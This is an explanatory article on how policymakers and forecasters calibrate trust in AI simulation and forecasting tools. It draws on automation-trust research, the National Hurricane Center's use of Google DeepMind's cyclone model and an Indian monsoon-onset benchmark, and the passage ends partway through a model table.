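# How policymakers calibrate trust in AI-based simulation and decision-support tools

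## What it means to trust a model the right amount

Governments use computer models to estimate things they cannot observe in time to act, such as where a hurricane will come ashore or how many hospital beds an epidemic will fill. The models are sometimes wrong, so an official who consults one has to judge how far to believe it. *Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the tool is for the task at hand. People err in both directions, following a tool when it is wrong and overriding it when it is right.

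The tools work in different ways. An equation-based simulation steps equations forward in time, as when a weather model computes tomorrow's air pressure from today's. An agent-based model simulates many individuals who follow rules, and computes the collective outcome of their actions, such as a traffic jam or a crush at an exit. A machine-learned forecast uses statistical patterns that a program has extracted from past records, often with little physical theory built in. In an LLM agent simulation, a large language model, a program that generates text, determines what the simulated individuals say and do. Advice tools are a more varied group. They take a single case or question and return a recommendation, a risk score or a draft, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects.

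"Policymakers" here means ministers, officials and planners, and the forecasters and analysts who advise them. The advisers belong in the group because a minister seldom sees a model's raw output, and someone else has usually already decided how much weight to give it.

### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary for describing trust in models comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and defined trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose by it. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is whether the person then follows the output, adjusts it or sets it aside. Trust influences reliance, but so do other things. An operator who trusts an autopilot may still leave it off because switching it on takes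 more effort than it saves, or because she is very confident in her own skill and prefers to steer by hand. A survey that asks officials how much they trust a model is therefore weak evidence of what they do with it.

Lee and See define calibration as how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. They add that trust has good *resolution* if it rises and falls with the tool's capability. An official who feels the same mild confidence in a one-day forecast and a ten-day forecast has poor resolution, even if that confidence is about right on average. Trust can also have *specificity*, which means it attaches to particular functions and moments, not just to the system as a whole. An analyst might trust an epidemic model's forecast of next week's hospital admissions but doubt its estimate of the effect of closing schools, and then doubt both once a new variant arrives.

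People base their trust in a tool on its past performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. According to Lee and See, trust based on only one of these can be fragile. For policy tools, evidence of performance is often missing. Forecasters can check a hurricane model many times in a season, but users of a simulation of a war that has not happened have to rely on its process and purpose.

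Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers.

Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a flood alarm catches nine floods in ten and gives a false alarm on only one dry day in twenty. Over 1,000 days with ten floods, it would sound correctly nine times and falsely about fifty times, and many people would stop listening to it. Parasuraman and Riley also describe *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without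 due regard for the people who have to operate it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

In a single case, these failures are called over-reliance, which is following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is overriding it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, produces over-reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* defines the bias more narrowly, as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. An official can over-rely without any such bias if she follows a wrong forecast and has no evidence available that contradicts it. Some people also show selective adherence, following advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe.

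### The model, its results and its makers

A minister who claims to trust "the model" may actually trust the scientist who presented it. Harper, Mustafee and Yearworth (2020), in *Facets of Trust in Simulation Studies*, describe a three-way relationship between a model, the modeller who builds it, and the stakeholders who must decide whether to act on it. Stakeholders judge the modeller's competence and goodwill, much of it early, while both sides are still defining the problem. Modellers also need grounds for trusting their own model. They get them from verification, which checks that the program does what its design specifies, and validation, which checks its output against evidence about what the model represents. Stakeholders judge the model directly too, by its apparent validity, the quality of its data and how well they can follow its assumptions. One study cited by Harper and colleagues,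 of models used for policy, found that decision-makers also judged models by whether the results fit their expectations.

Harper and colleagues define trust differently from Lee and See, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In their account, a stakeholder acts on a result when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives. She might therefore trust a model enough to rearrange a hospital's appointments but not enough to close the hospital.

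Trust in a model also differs from trust in one of its results. A model with an excellent record can give a bad answer because someone entered the wrong data or asked about conditions far from any it has been applied to before. Harper and colleagues take a list of errors from the simulation researcher Osman Balci: rejecting results that are accurate enough, accepting results that are not, and solving the wrong problem. The first two are under-reliance and over-reliance. The third is harder to detect because counting right and wrong answers will not reveal it. For example, a model may forecast hospital admissions perfectly when the minister needed to know about intensive-care nurses.

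Decision-makers seem to leave many simulation studies unused. In the reviews that Harper and colleagues collect, 28 per cent of supply-chain papers and 14 per cent of healthcare papers reported that anyone had implemented the results. These figures alone do not show under-reliance, because the reviews do not assess how often the results were good enough to act on.

Accuracy alone does not determine how much people trust a model. Yilmaz and Liu (2020), in *Model credibility revisited*, point out that users with different goals can place different trust in two equally accurate models, and that people unfamiliar with a field are likely to find its models credible too easily. Predictable errors do less harm to trust, because someone who knows where a model goes wrong may still be willing to use it elsewhere.

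### Two officials and a hundred cases

A small example shows how the two kinds of error trade off. A tool answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. Two officials see its answers and may each follow or override any of them. Overriding an answer corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool where it is right (80 cases) | 76 | 60 |
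| Follows the tool where it is wrong (20 cases) | 15 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 5 = 81 | 60 + 15 = 75 |
| Over-reliance rate | 15/20 = 75% | 5/20 = 25% |
| Under-reliance rate | 4/80 = 5% | 20/80 = 25% |

Official B catches 15 of the tool's 20 errors, while A catches only 5. But B also rejects 20 right answers, so she scores 75, below the 80 she would have scored by always following the tool. A rejects only four right answers and scores 81. An official can therefore be sceptical without being well calibrated. Overriding the tool helps on average only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the official overrides.

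If the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, and the official's over-reliance and under-reliance rates are *o* and *u*, her share of correct decisions is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). The ranking of the two officials therefore depends on *p*. With the same habits and a tool that is right in only 60 cases, A would score 67 and B would still score 75. Their scores are equal when the tool is right about 71 per cent of the time. Above that rate A scores higher, so B's habits suit a less accurate tool than the one she has.

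Which official is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Official A accepts ten more wrong answers than B, and B rejects sixteen more right ones than A. B is the better official if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

An official can know exactly how accurate a tool is and still rely on it poorly. Suppose she knows it is right 80 per cent of the time, so she follows it in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and overrides it in the other 20. If she cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones and picks the 80 at random, she can expect 64 correct decisions from following and 4 from overriding, or 68 in all. She could expect 80 by following it every time, and to do better than that she needs some sign of which answers are wrong.

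### Stated probabilities

One possible sign is the confidence a tool attaches to its output. Many forecasts are given as probabilities, which are *calibrated* if events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. The table compares three imaginary tools over the same 100 days, 30 of which had heavy rain.

| Tool | Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
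|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Graded | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Graded | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Muted | 40% | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| Muted | 60% | 30 | 30 | 100% |

Forecasters call a tool's ability to separate wet days from dry ones discrimination. The flat tool is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate them at all. The muted tool is badly calibrated, since its figures are off by 40 points every time, but it separates them without error. The graded tool is calibrated and separates them partly.

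The same two properties apply to a tool that gives an answer and a confidence in it, with "the answer was right" in place of "it rained". Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, distinguish *metacognitive bias*, which is long-run over- or underconfidence, from *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well a system's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads the user to misread a confidence score, while zero sensitivity makes the score uninformative. Relabelling the scores to match the tool's track record can often fix poor calibration, but fixing low sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

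Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much people benefit from an AI's sensitivity, meaning how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their minds. On their own they were right 55 per cent of the time. They reached 67 per cent with an AI that was 66 per cent accurate but whose confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, and 78 per cent with an equally accurate AI whose sensitivity was almost perfect. Participants also reached 78 per cent with an AI that had the same near-perfect sensitivity but was only 55 per cent accurate, no better than they were on their own.

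The explanation is that people should follow the AI when, given the confidence it shows, it is more likely to be right than they are. A sensitive AI lets them apply this rule case by case. Li and Steyvers show mathematically that sensitivity makes no difference to a person who would otherwise be guessing, because that person should always take the AI's answer. Participants in the experiment also had an advantage that few ministers have. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could find out how well the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy.

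Without such feedback, confidence can mislead. Lee and colleagues, who present an argument rather than a new experiment, cite studies in which an AI's confidence ratings or explanations changed people's trust without improving their accuracy. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports experiments that found an "illusion of confidence", in which people credit AI systems with more confidence than they should. Telling users the system's overall accuracy may prevent this.

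### When to act

To decide whether to act on a forecast, an official needs to know the stakes as well as the probability, even when the probability is perfectly calibrated. In the usual model, set out by the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, taking a precaution costs *C* whether or not the event occurs, and taking none leads to a loss *L* only if it does. If the event has probability *p*, the expected cost of doing nothing is *pL*, so acting is cheaper whenever *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. Where a precaution prevents only part of the damage, *L* is the part it prevents. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which the user should take whenever the probability is above 10 per cent.

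An official who follows this rule will often take precautions against harm that doesn't occur. If she acts on a calibrated forecast of an 11 per cent chance of harm, no harm occurs in 89 cases out of 100, but the precautions are still correct. Critics would be wrong to count them as false alarms and conclude that she trusts the forecast too much.

The three rain tools show how calibration and discrimination affect the cost of decisions. The muted tool is the least calibrated, but it is the most useful to someone who knows its record. If closing low-lying roads costs 20 a day and rain on open roads costs 100, the threshold for closing them is a 20 per cent chance of rain. Never closing them costs 3,000 over the 100 days. The flat tool always gives 30 per cent, so its user closes the roads every day, at a cost of 2,000. The graded tool's user closes them on 50 days and leaves them open on 5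 days when it rains, which costs 1,500 in total. A user who takes the muted tool at face value also closes the roads every day, at a cost of 2,000. A user who knows from its record that "40 per cent" has always meant a dry day closes them on only 30 days, which costs 600, the same as with a perfect forecast.

The rule assumes that *C* and *L* are in the same units, which is awkward when one is money and the other is lives. It also minimises average cost over many decisions, but a government may face a given disaster only once. Stephenson (2025) derives the variance of the total loss as well as its expected value, which matters to anyone who could not survive a run of large losses.

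### Models that predict and models that explore

The cases so far have all had an outcome to compare with the tool's output, but many policy models have none. Steven Bankes, of the American research institute RAND, addressed this problem in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) by distinguishing two approaches. A *consolidative* model combines what is known about a system, and its users treat it as a stand-in for the real system and use it to make predictions. In *exploratory modelling*, analysts run computational experiments under many different assumptions to see which conclusions hold and which depend on a guess.

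An earlier RAND note, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), makes the argument more fully and calls consolidative models "predictive". Bankes was writing about enormous combat simulations that nobody could check. He argued that the root of the trouble was the lack of testing rather than the size, because engineers had built very large, successful models of airflow and nuclear explosions, whose predictions could be tested by experiment. For most policy questions, the experiment is impossible (no one can repeat a world war), the historical data are too thin, or small uncertainties in the inputs grow into large ones in the results. Adding detail to such a model makes it look more realistic without making it any better tested. Bankes wanted analysts to use the computer as a kind of blackboard for working out an argument. He wrote that "the argument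 is the central result", and it should persuade on its merits, not because it came from a computer.

Each kind of modelling therefore needs its own test of trust. The test for a consolidative model is its record, which covers how large its errors were, whether they were smaller than those of a simple baseline (forecasters call this skill), and whether events happened as often as its probabilities implied. For exploratory work, *Validation of exploratory modeling* moves the test from the model to the research strategy. This test covers the set of models the analysts considered, how they sampled cases from that set, and the logic that leads from the runs to the conclusion.

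Suppose analysts compare a sea wall with relocating a town, under 500 combinations of assumptions about sea level, storms and population, and the wall is cheaper in 400. This does not mean the wall has an 80 per cent chance of being cheaper, because the analysts did not select the combinations in proportion to their likelihood. The other 100 runs may be more useful to an official. If relocation is cheaper whenever the sea rises by more than a metre, she can ask oceanographers how likely that is. She should also ask whether the analysts left out a plausible assumption that would reverse the result. These questions matter much more than how closely any single run resembles the future.

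Bankes classed every model with significant remaining uncertainty as non-predictive, which seems too strict for probability forecasts. A seasonal rainfall forecast can be very uncertain about any one year, but forecasters can still check over enough years whether events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. This check requires comparable cases with known outcomes, and it is weak when there are few of them. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of drought in each of ten seasons and drought comes in five, her probabilities may be too low, but calibrated forecasts would still see five or more droughts about 15 per cent of the time by chance.

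## Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind's model

Hurricane forecasters regularly handle comparable cases and learn the outcome of each within days. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of the National Weather Service, predicts the path and strength of tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, and nearly 30 countries use its forecasts and warnings. In 2025 its forecasters began to use a machine-learned model from the AI company Google DeepMind. Over that season, the model predicted the positions of Atlantic storms up to three days ahead more accurately than the forecasters did.

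### A model that learns from past weather

A physics-based weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations that govern it, which takes a supercomputer hours. A learned model starts from the same conditions but applies relationships between wind, pressure, temperature and other variables that it learned from decades of past weather. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, and the model can now produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute.

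That speed makes it easy to produce large ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts of the same storm. The spread of an ensemble's tracks indicates how uncertain the forecast is, and their average, the ensemble mean, gives a single best guess. Google DeepMind ran 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

A second kind of model can help forecasters even if it is no more accurate than the first, because the two tend to make different errors. Suppose a physics-based model puts a landfall 40 miles too far west and a learned model puts it 30 miles too far east. Their average is 5 miles off. If both had erred to the west, the average would have been 35 miles off. Forecasters can also treat disagreement between the models as a sign that the storm is hard to predict. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, who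 then held that post, saw a role for both kinds of model for this reason.

The NHC adopted the new models gradually. Hogsett described 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning about them and building trust. Before the 2025 season, a group of testers had access to DeepMind's forecasts for about two months, according to Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, and a Google product manager sat with an NHC forecaster to review a display comparing the new tracks with those of established models. The first prominent live test was Hurricane Erin in August 2025. The Florida television station WPLG Local 10 reported in *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) that the model did better on Erin than many of the leading conventional ones, and asked whether the success would last. By the time Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October, NHC forecasters were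 citing the model in many of their published forecast discussions, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

Forecasters were citing a model whose reasoning they could not follow. In Freedman's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, called it harder to use in some ways than the established models because it relies on patterns in past data and is not based on physics. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, was similarly uneasy, saying in Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that meteorologists like to know why an answer is right. Lee and See's three grounds for trust include past performance and process. Forecasters had little insight into the model's process, so they depended heavily on its past performance.

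### How the NHC scores a forecast

The NHC issues an official forecast every six hours, giving the storm's position and maximum wind at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the storm, analysts review the evidence and produce a *best track*, the NHC's final record of the storm's position and strength. Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same moment. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

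Errors alone can mislead, since some storms are harder to predict than others. The NHC therefore also runs a deliberately simple baseline model called CLIPER5. It uses the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms, with no information about the present atmosphere. *Skill* is the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

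*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean error of 20.1 nautical miles (37 kilometres) for official Atlantic track forecasts made 12 hours ahead in 2025. The baseline's error was 41.5, so the skill was 100 × (41.5 − 20.1) / 41.5, or about 52 per cent. At 48 hours the official error was 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline's was 190.6, which gives a skill of 72 per cent. Forecasters improve more on simple extrapolation at 48 hours because the storm has had more time to turn.

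A model's skill is negative when its forecasts are less accurate than the baseline. The physics-based European model is among the better ones at forecasting storm tracks, but its 12-hour forecasts of Atlantic wind speed in 2025 were off by 9.2 knots on average, compared with 8.4 for the intensity baseline. Its skill was about −10 per cent, so a forecaster would have done better to ignore those wind speed forecasts.

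The official intensity forecasts show why the baseline matters. Their 48-hour error in the Atlantic was 13.7 knots in 2025, 37 per cent above the average of the previous five years. The baseline's error rose more, by 40 per cent, so skill increased slightly, from 39 to 41 per cent. The NHC still missed its formal performance goal of 10 knots, because that goal is set in terms of raw error. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to the high share of cases in which storms strengthened rapidly.

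To compare a model with the official forecast, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores both on the same forecast times. It also scores each model in a version that forecasters could have had in time. A physics-based run that arrives an hour after the official forecast goes out can't inform that forecast, so the NHC takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's latest position.

### The 2025 results

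The table gives mean track errors in nautical miles for the official forecast and for the mean of DeepMind's ensemble. The official figures differ a little from those above because this comparison covers fewer forecasts.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
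| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's advantage in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours as slight. That is a fair description of the skill scores, which at 48 hours were 78 per cent for DeepMind and 74 per cent for the official forecast. But DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18 per cent smaller than the official ones at every range from 24 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the model excelled from 48 to 120 hours, and its four-day error was 27 per cent smaller than the official one.

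The forecasters did better on wind speed. In the Atlantic, the two sets of errors differed by at most 1.5 knots at every range, with the official forecast ahead at 12 and 120 hours and DeepMind's a little ahead from 36 to 60. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every range, by between 0.7 and 2.7 knots. The *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) found that the official Atlantic forecasts also caught more episodes of rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, than any model available in real time, and scored higher on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

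The Atlantic comparison rests on 135 forecasts at 48 hours and only 59 at 120 hours. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so the Atlantic forecasts come from at most 11 named storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be right or wrong together because they share most of the same weather, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate storms would. The official forecast was slightly ahead at five days in the Atlantic, but that result could easily have been reversed. The advantage of DeepMind's model at two and three days is more convincing because it appeared in both oceans.

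Google DeepMind's own tests on storms from 2023 and 2024 also found that its model improved on earlier ones. Its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as their two-day forecasts. Retrospective tests are weaker evidence than live ones because developers already know how the storms turned out. Hogsett, Franklin, and two of the people who score the model for the NHC, Cangialosi and Martinez, also co-wrote the scientific paper that reports the tests. The arithmetic used to score forecasts leaves little room for favouritism, but people who helped to develop a tool are less independent judges of it than outsiders.

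### The NHC's public claim

Interviewers for the weather service's Q&A asked Hogsett for an example of AI making a forecast significantly more accurate. He first urged readers to focus on the official forecast, which he called "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast". That claim was wrong for Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 at every range from 12 to 96 hours.

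Hogsett's claim is easier to defend over the longer record. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the best *consensus* aids, which combine several models, and about 5 per cent more skilful than the best individual model with a record for the whole period. That comparison did not include DeepMind's model because it had only one season of forecasts. Hogsett may also have been thinking of overall quality, including wind speed, where the official forecast did as well or better. But he was answering a question about the new models, and a reader would naturally assume his answer covered them.

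His advice was still sound. An official forecast takes into account DeepMind's track and everything else the forecasters know, and it includes warnings about wind and flooding that the track alone doesn't provide. A county official therefore has good reason to follow it even if DeepMind's track has a smaller average error. The NHC could have given that reason and acknowledged the exception, as its verification report does. An official who discovers the exception later may wonder what else the NHC left out of its public version.

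In the 2025 Atlantic season, forecasters' departures from DeepMind's predicted track made their track forecasts for 24 to 72 hours ahead less accurate on average. In hindsight, they relied too little on the model at that range. Their choice was reasonable at the time, because they had no record of its performance in a live season, and forecasts from some AI models did not always arrive when needed.

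One of the forecasters' aids, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), weights each model by its past performance and corrects for its known biases. This is a formal version of calibrated trust, but it requires a record of each model's past forecasts. In the 2025 Atlantic season, HCCA's 48-hour track error was 52.5 nautical miles, compared with 41.4 for DeepMind's model.

### Melissa

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category, became the best-known example in the new model's favour. According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), physics-based models were at first split between a weak storm hitting Haiti and a stronger one turning towards Jamaica. Five days ahead, DeepMind's ensemble gave an 80 per cent chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica, rising to near certainty three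 days ahead. The NHC gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, the first time it had forecast that strength for a storm still in Category 1.

By then the forecasters had spent months checking the model against other storms, and they wrote that it had increased their confidence. This is good evidence that the model influenced them, but weaker evidence of how much, since nobody can know what they would have forecast without it. In their preview, Cangialosi and colleagues also credit better regional hurricane models, which are physics-based. The official intensity forecasts for Melissa beat every model, including DeepMind's, at nearly every range. The official track forecast issued four days before landfall crossed western Jamaica only about 11 nautical miles from where the storm arrived. Melissa is therefore at least as much a success for forecasters who combined several tools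 as for DeepMind's model.

Hogsett named Melissa as a storm in which the AI models had stood out, but he declined to judge a model by it and added that traditional models had done better on other storms. A Google DeepMind representative gave Freedman the same caution. They are right to be cautious, because one storm cannot show whether events that a model gives an 80 per cent chance happen 80 per cent of the time or only 50. People also remember dramatic successes much longer than ordinary misses, which makes a famous storm a particularly bad sample for judging a model.

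### The 2026 season

In 2026 the model's lead in track forecasting grew. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, published scores that Franklin had compiled up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's at five days. DeepMind and the official forecast were roughly level on wind speed, and HCCA did best. The scores did not cover the European models.

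Forecast models then disagreed sharply about Hurricane Isaias. In early October, physics-based models had the storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's had it heading for the western Florida Panhandle. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that at 11 a.m. on 7 October the NHC moved its track east, though not as far as DeepMind's or HCCA's. The NHC also issued coastal watches, citing the eastern forecasts of a stronger, faster storm. That night it was still giving extra weight to DeepMind's model and HCCA. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane.

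A simple average of the models' forecasts would have been less accurate for Isaias than DeepMind's alone, because the physics-based tracks were wrong. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main European and American physics-based ensembles were too far west and at least a day late. The analysis comes from HurriLab, a weather technology company that Hogsett founded in June 2026 after leaving the NHC. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told Meszaros that the NHC's blended forecast again beat DeepMind's on wind speed.

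Isaias is still only one storm, and the Atlantic had few others. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms there, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. Most of the year's evidence will come from the eastern Pacific, which had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes, according to NOAA figures in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026). By early December the NHC had not published a verification of the season. Its full report on 2025 appeared at the end of March 2026. In Franklin's preliminary update in mid-October, DeepMind's model was still more accurate than the official track forecast in both oceans.

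Frequent changes to the model are a problem for forecasters who now want to rely on it more. Developers update physics-based models at most once a year, but Lowry told Meszaros that AI models can change within months or even weeks. By September 2026, Google was already showing forecasts from an experimental successor, WeatherNext 3. Forecasters have to evaluate each new version on its own record, although HurriLab found the DeepMind versions almost tied on Isaias.

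DeepMind's record does not extend to other learned models. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but Lowry describes its intensity skill as essentially negative. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that, in tests on the 2025 storms, cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size. The correction did not yet apply to the AI ensemble, which forecasters mostly use. A forecaster could reasonably have trusted this model's track forecasts and ignored its intensity forecasts.

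### Steady forecasts and the people who act on them

The NHC wants its forecasts to be consistent as well as accurate. Over 2023 to 2025, its four- and five-day forecasts changed less from one six-hourly cycle to the next than those of the leading models, and Cangialosi and colleagues argue that this gives users a more stable basis for planning. Their comparison did not include DeepMind's model, but Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026, suggests that the model might have been less consistent than the official forecasts. DeepMind's track errors for Lowell were much smaller than the official ones, but its early tracks shifted far more between cycles.

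Forecasters generally wait to see whether a shift in the models persists before fully adopting it. Lowry writes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this, because steady forecasts help people make hard decisions, such as whether to order a large evacuation. This may explain some of the NHC's shortfall against DeepMind, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. If forecasters move only part of the way towards a new track that later proves right, their next forecasts will tend to move further in the same direction. An emergency manager on the Florida Panhandle who knew this on 7 October had reason to prepare for more of an eastward shift than the official forecast showed. A manager who took steadiness as a sign of accuracy would have been misled, because a forecast can stay the same and still be wrong.

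Emergency managers can do their jobs without reading verification reports. They see the forecasters' accuracy indirectly in the *forecast cone*, the widening band on NHC maps that shows the probable path of the storm's centre. The NHC builds the cone from circles around the forecast positions, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the official errors at that range over the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle had a radius of 62 nautical miles at two days and 200 at five. A manager who reads the cone properly can therefore tell how accurate the forecasts have been, and knows that the centre falls outside a given circle about a third of the time.

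But the cone has the same width for every storm in a season, so in the previous section's terms it is calibrated on average but has no resolution. It was as wide for Isaias, when the models disagreed, as for a storm on which they all agreed. It is also slow to reflect better tools, since only one of the five seasons used to set the 2026 cone included DeepMind's model. Large ensembles could supply probabilities for a particular storm, which a manager could weigh against the cost of a precaution. Someone would first have to check over many storms that those probabilities were calibrated.

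For the rest, the county official relies on the people between her and the model. Before Hurricane Melissa, the NHC weighed DeepMind's model against others and gave its forecast to Jamaica's meteorological service, which passed it on to Jamaican officials. Those officials didn't need an opinion about machine learning, as long as the meteorological service had judged the NHC well and the NHC had judged the model well. The county official's own experience is a poor substitute for such judgments because one county sees few hurricanes. It may also mislead her about average accuracy, since official track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings are in force, probably because aircraft are then taking measurements in and around the storm.

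The NHC's outlooks for whether a storm will form are easier to check, because they are percentages and there are hundreds of them each year. In the Atlantic in 2025, the two-day outlooks were generally well calibrated. In the seven-day outlooks, storms formed more often than forecast when the stated chance was between 10 and 30 per cent, so a manager planning a week ahead should treat those figures as a little low.

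## India's agriculture ministry and AI monsoon forecasts

The monsoon reaches each part of India once a year, so anyone who forecasts its arrival builds up a record far more slowly than hurricane forecasters, who learn within days whether they were right and usually have another storm to forecast soon after. In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare chose a blend of two AI weather models and historical rainfall records for the arrival forecasts it sent to about 38 million farmers in 13 states.

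Many Indian farmers have no irrigation and sow when the rains arrive. If they sow after the first wet days and a long dry spell follows, the crop may fail. Waiting is safer but can reduce the yield. When the rains arrive also affects which crop to grow and how much to spend on it, and farmers have to make some of these decisions weeks ahead. The economist Amir Jina says in the University of Chicago's account of the programme that once the rain starts, it can be too late to switch crops, plant more land or take a job in the city for the season.

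Farmers' existing forecasts were little help with this. The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, predicts weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. But that date has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026, *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*). For other regions, the IMD forecast the monsoon's advance only one to three days ahead.

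In 2024 the ministry tried sending seasonal forecasts by text message, with help from Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that advises small farmers by phone. One lesson in PxD's *Scaling Insights* was that the messages should be open about how accurate past forecasts had been. Nobody had such a record for local forecasts several weeks ahead. A team led by the University of Chicago built one by running weather models on past years and scoring what they would have predicted.

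### Defining the start of the rains

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*. A decision-oriented benchmark scores models on the event and the kinds of error that matter to a particular decision, in this case when to sow.

The team started from a definition of monsoon onset that agricultural researchers already used. Onset is the first day of the first five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical five-day wet spell in that place. The definition also requires that no ten-day period in the following 30 days has less than 5 millimetres of rain. This second condition rules out false starts, but it is very hard to forecast, because a model predicting an onset five days away would have to get the rainfall right for about 35 days.

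For the benchmark, the team therefore dropped the dry-spell condition and counted only wet spells after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon has reached Kerala since 1901. This removed about 74 per cent of the false starts, but it also excluded any genuine onset in May.

In *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026) later tested the missing part, which was whether the same models could predict a false onset, a wet spell followed by a long dry one. Their baseline was the historical frequency of such events over 124 years, and in central India the models did better than it. Single forecasts were good up to about ten days ahead and then weakened, while ensembles kept some value out to 30 days. But the models were systematically overconfident when they gave high probabilities of a false onset.

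### Seven models and the historical average

The benchmark covered six AI models, which learn from past weather as the hurricane model does, and one physics-based model for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts | Physics-based ensemble | Comparison only |
| AIFS | European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts | Learned, single forecast | Chosen |
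| NeuralGCM | Google | Part physics, part learned; ensemble | Chosen |
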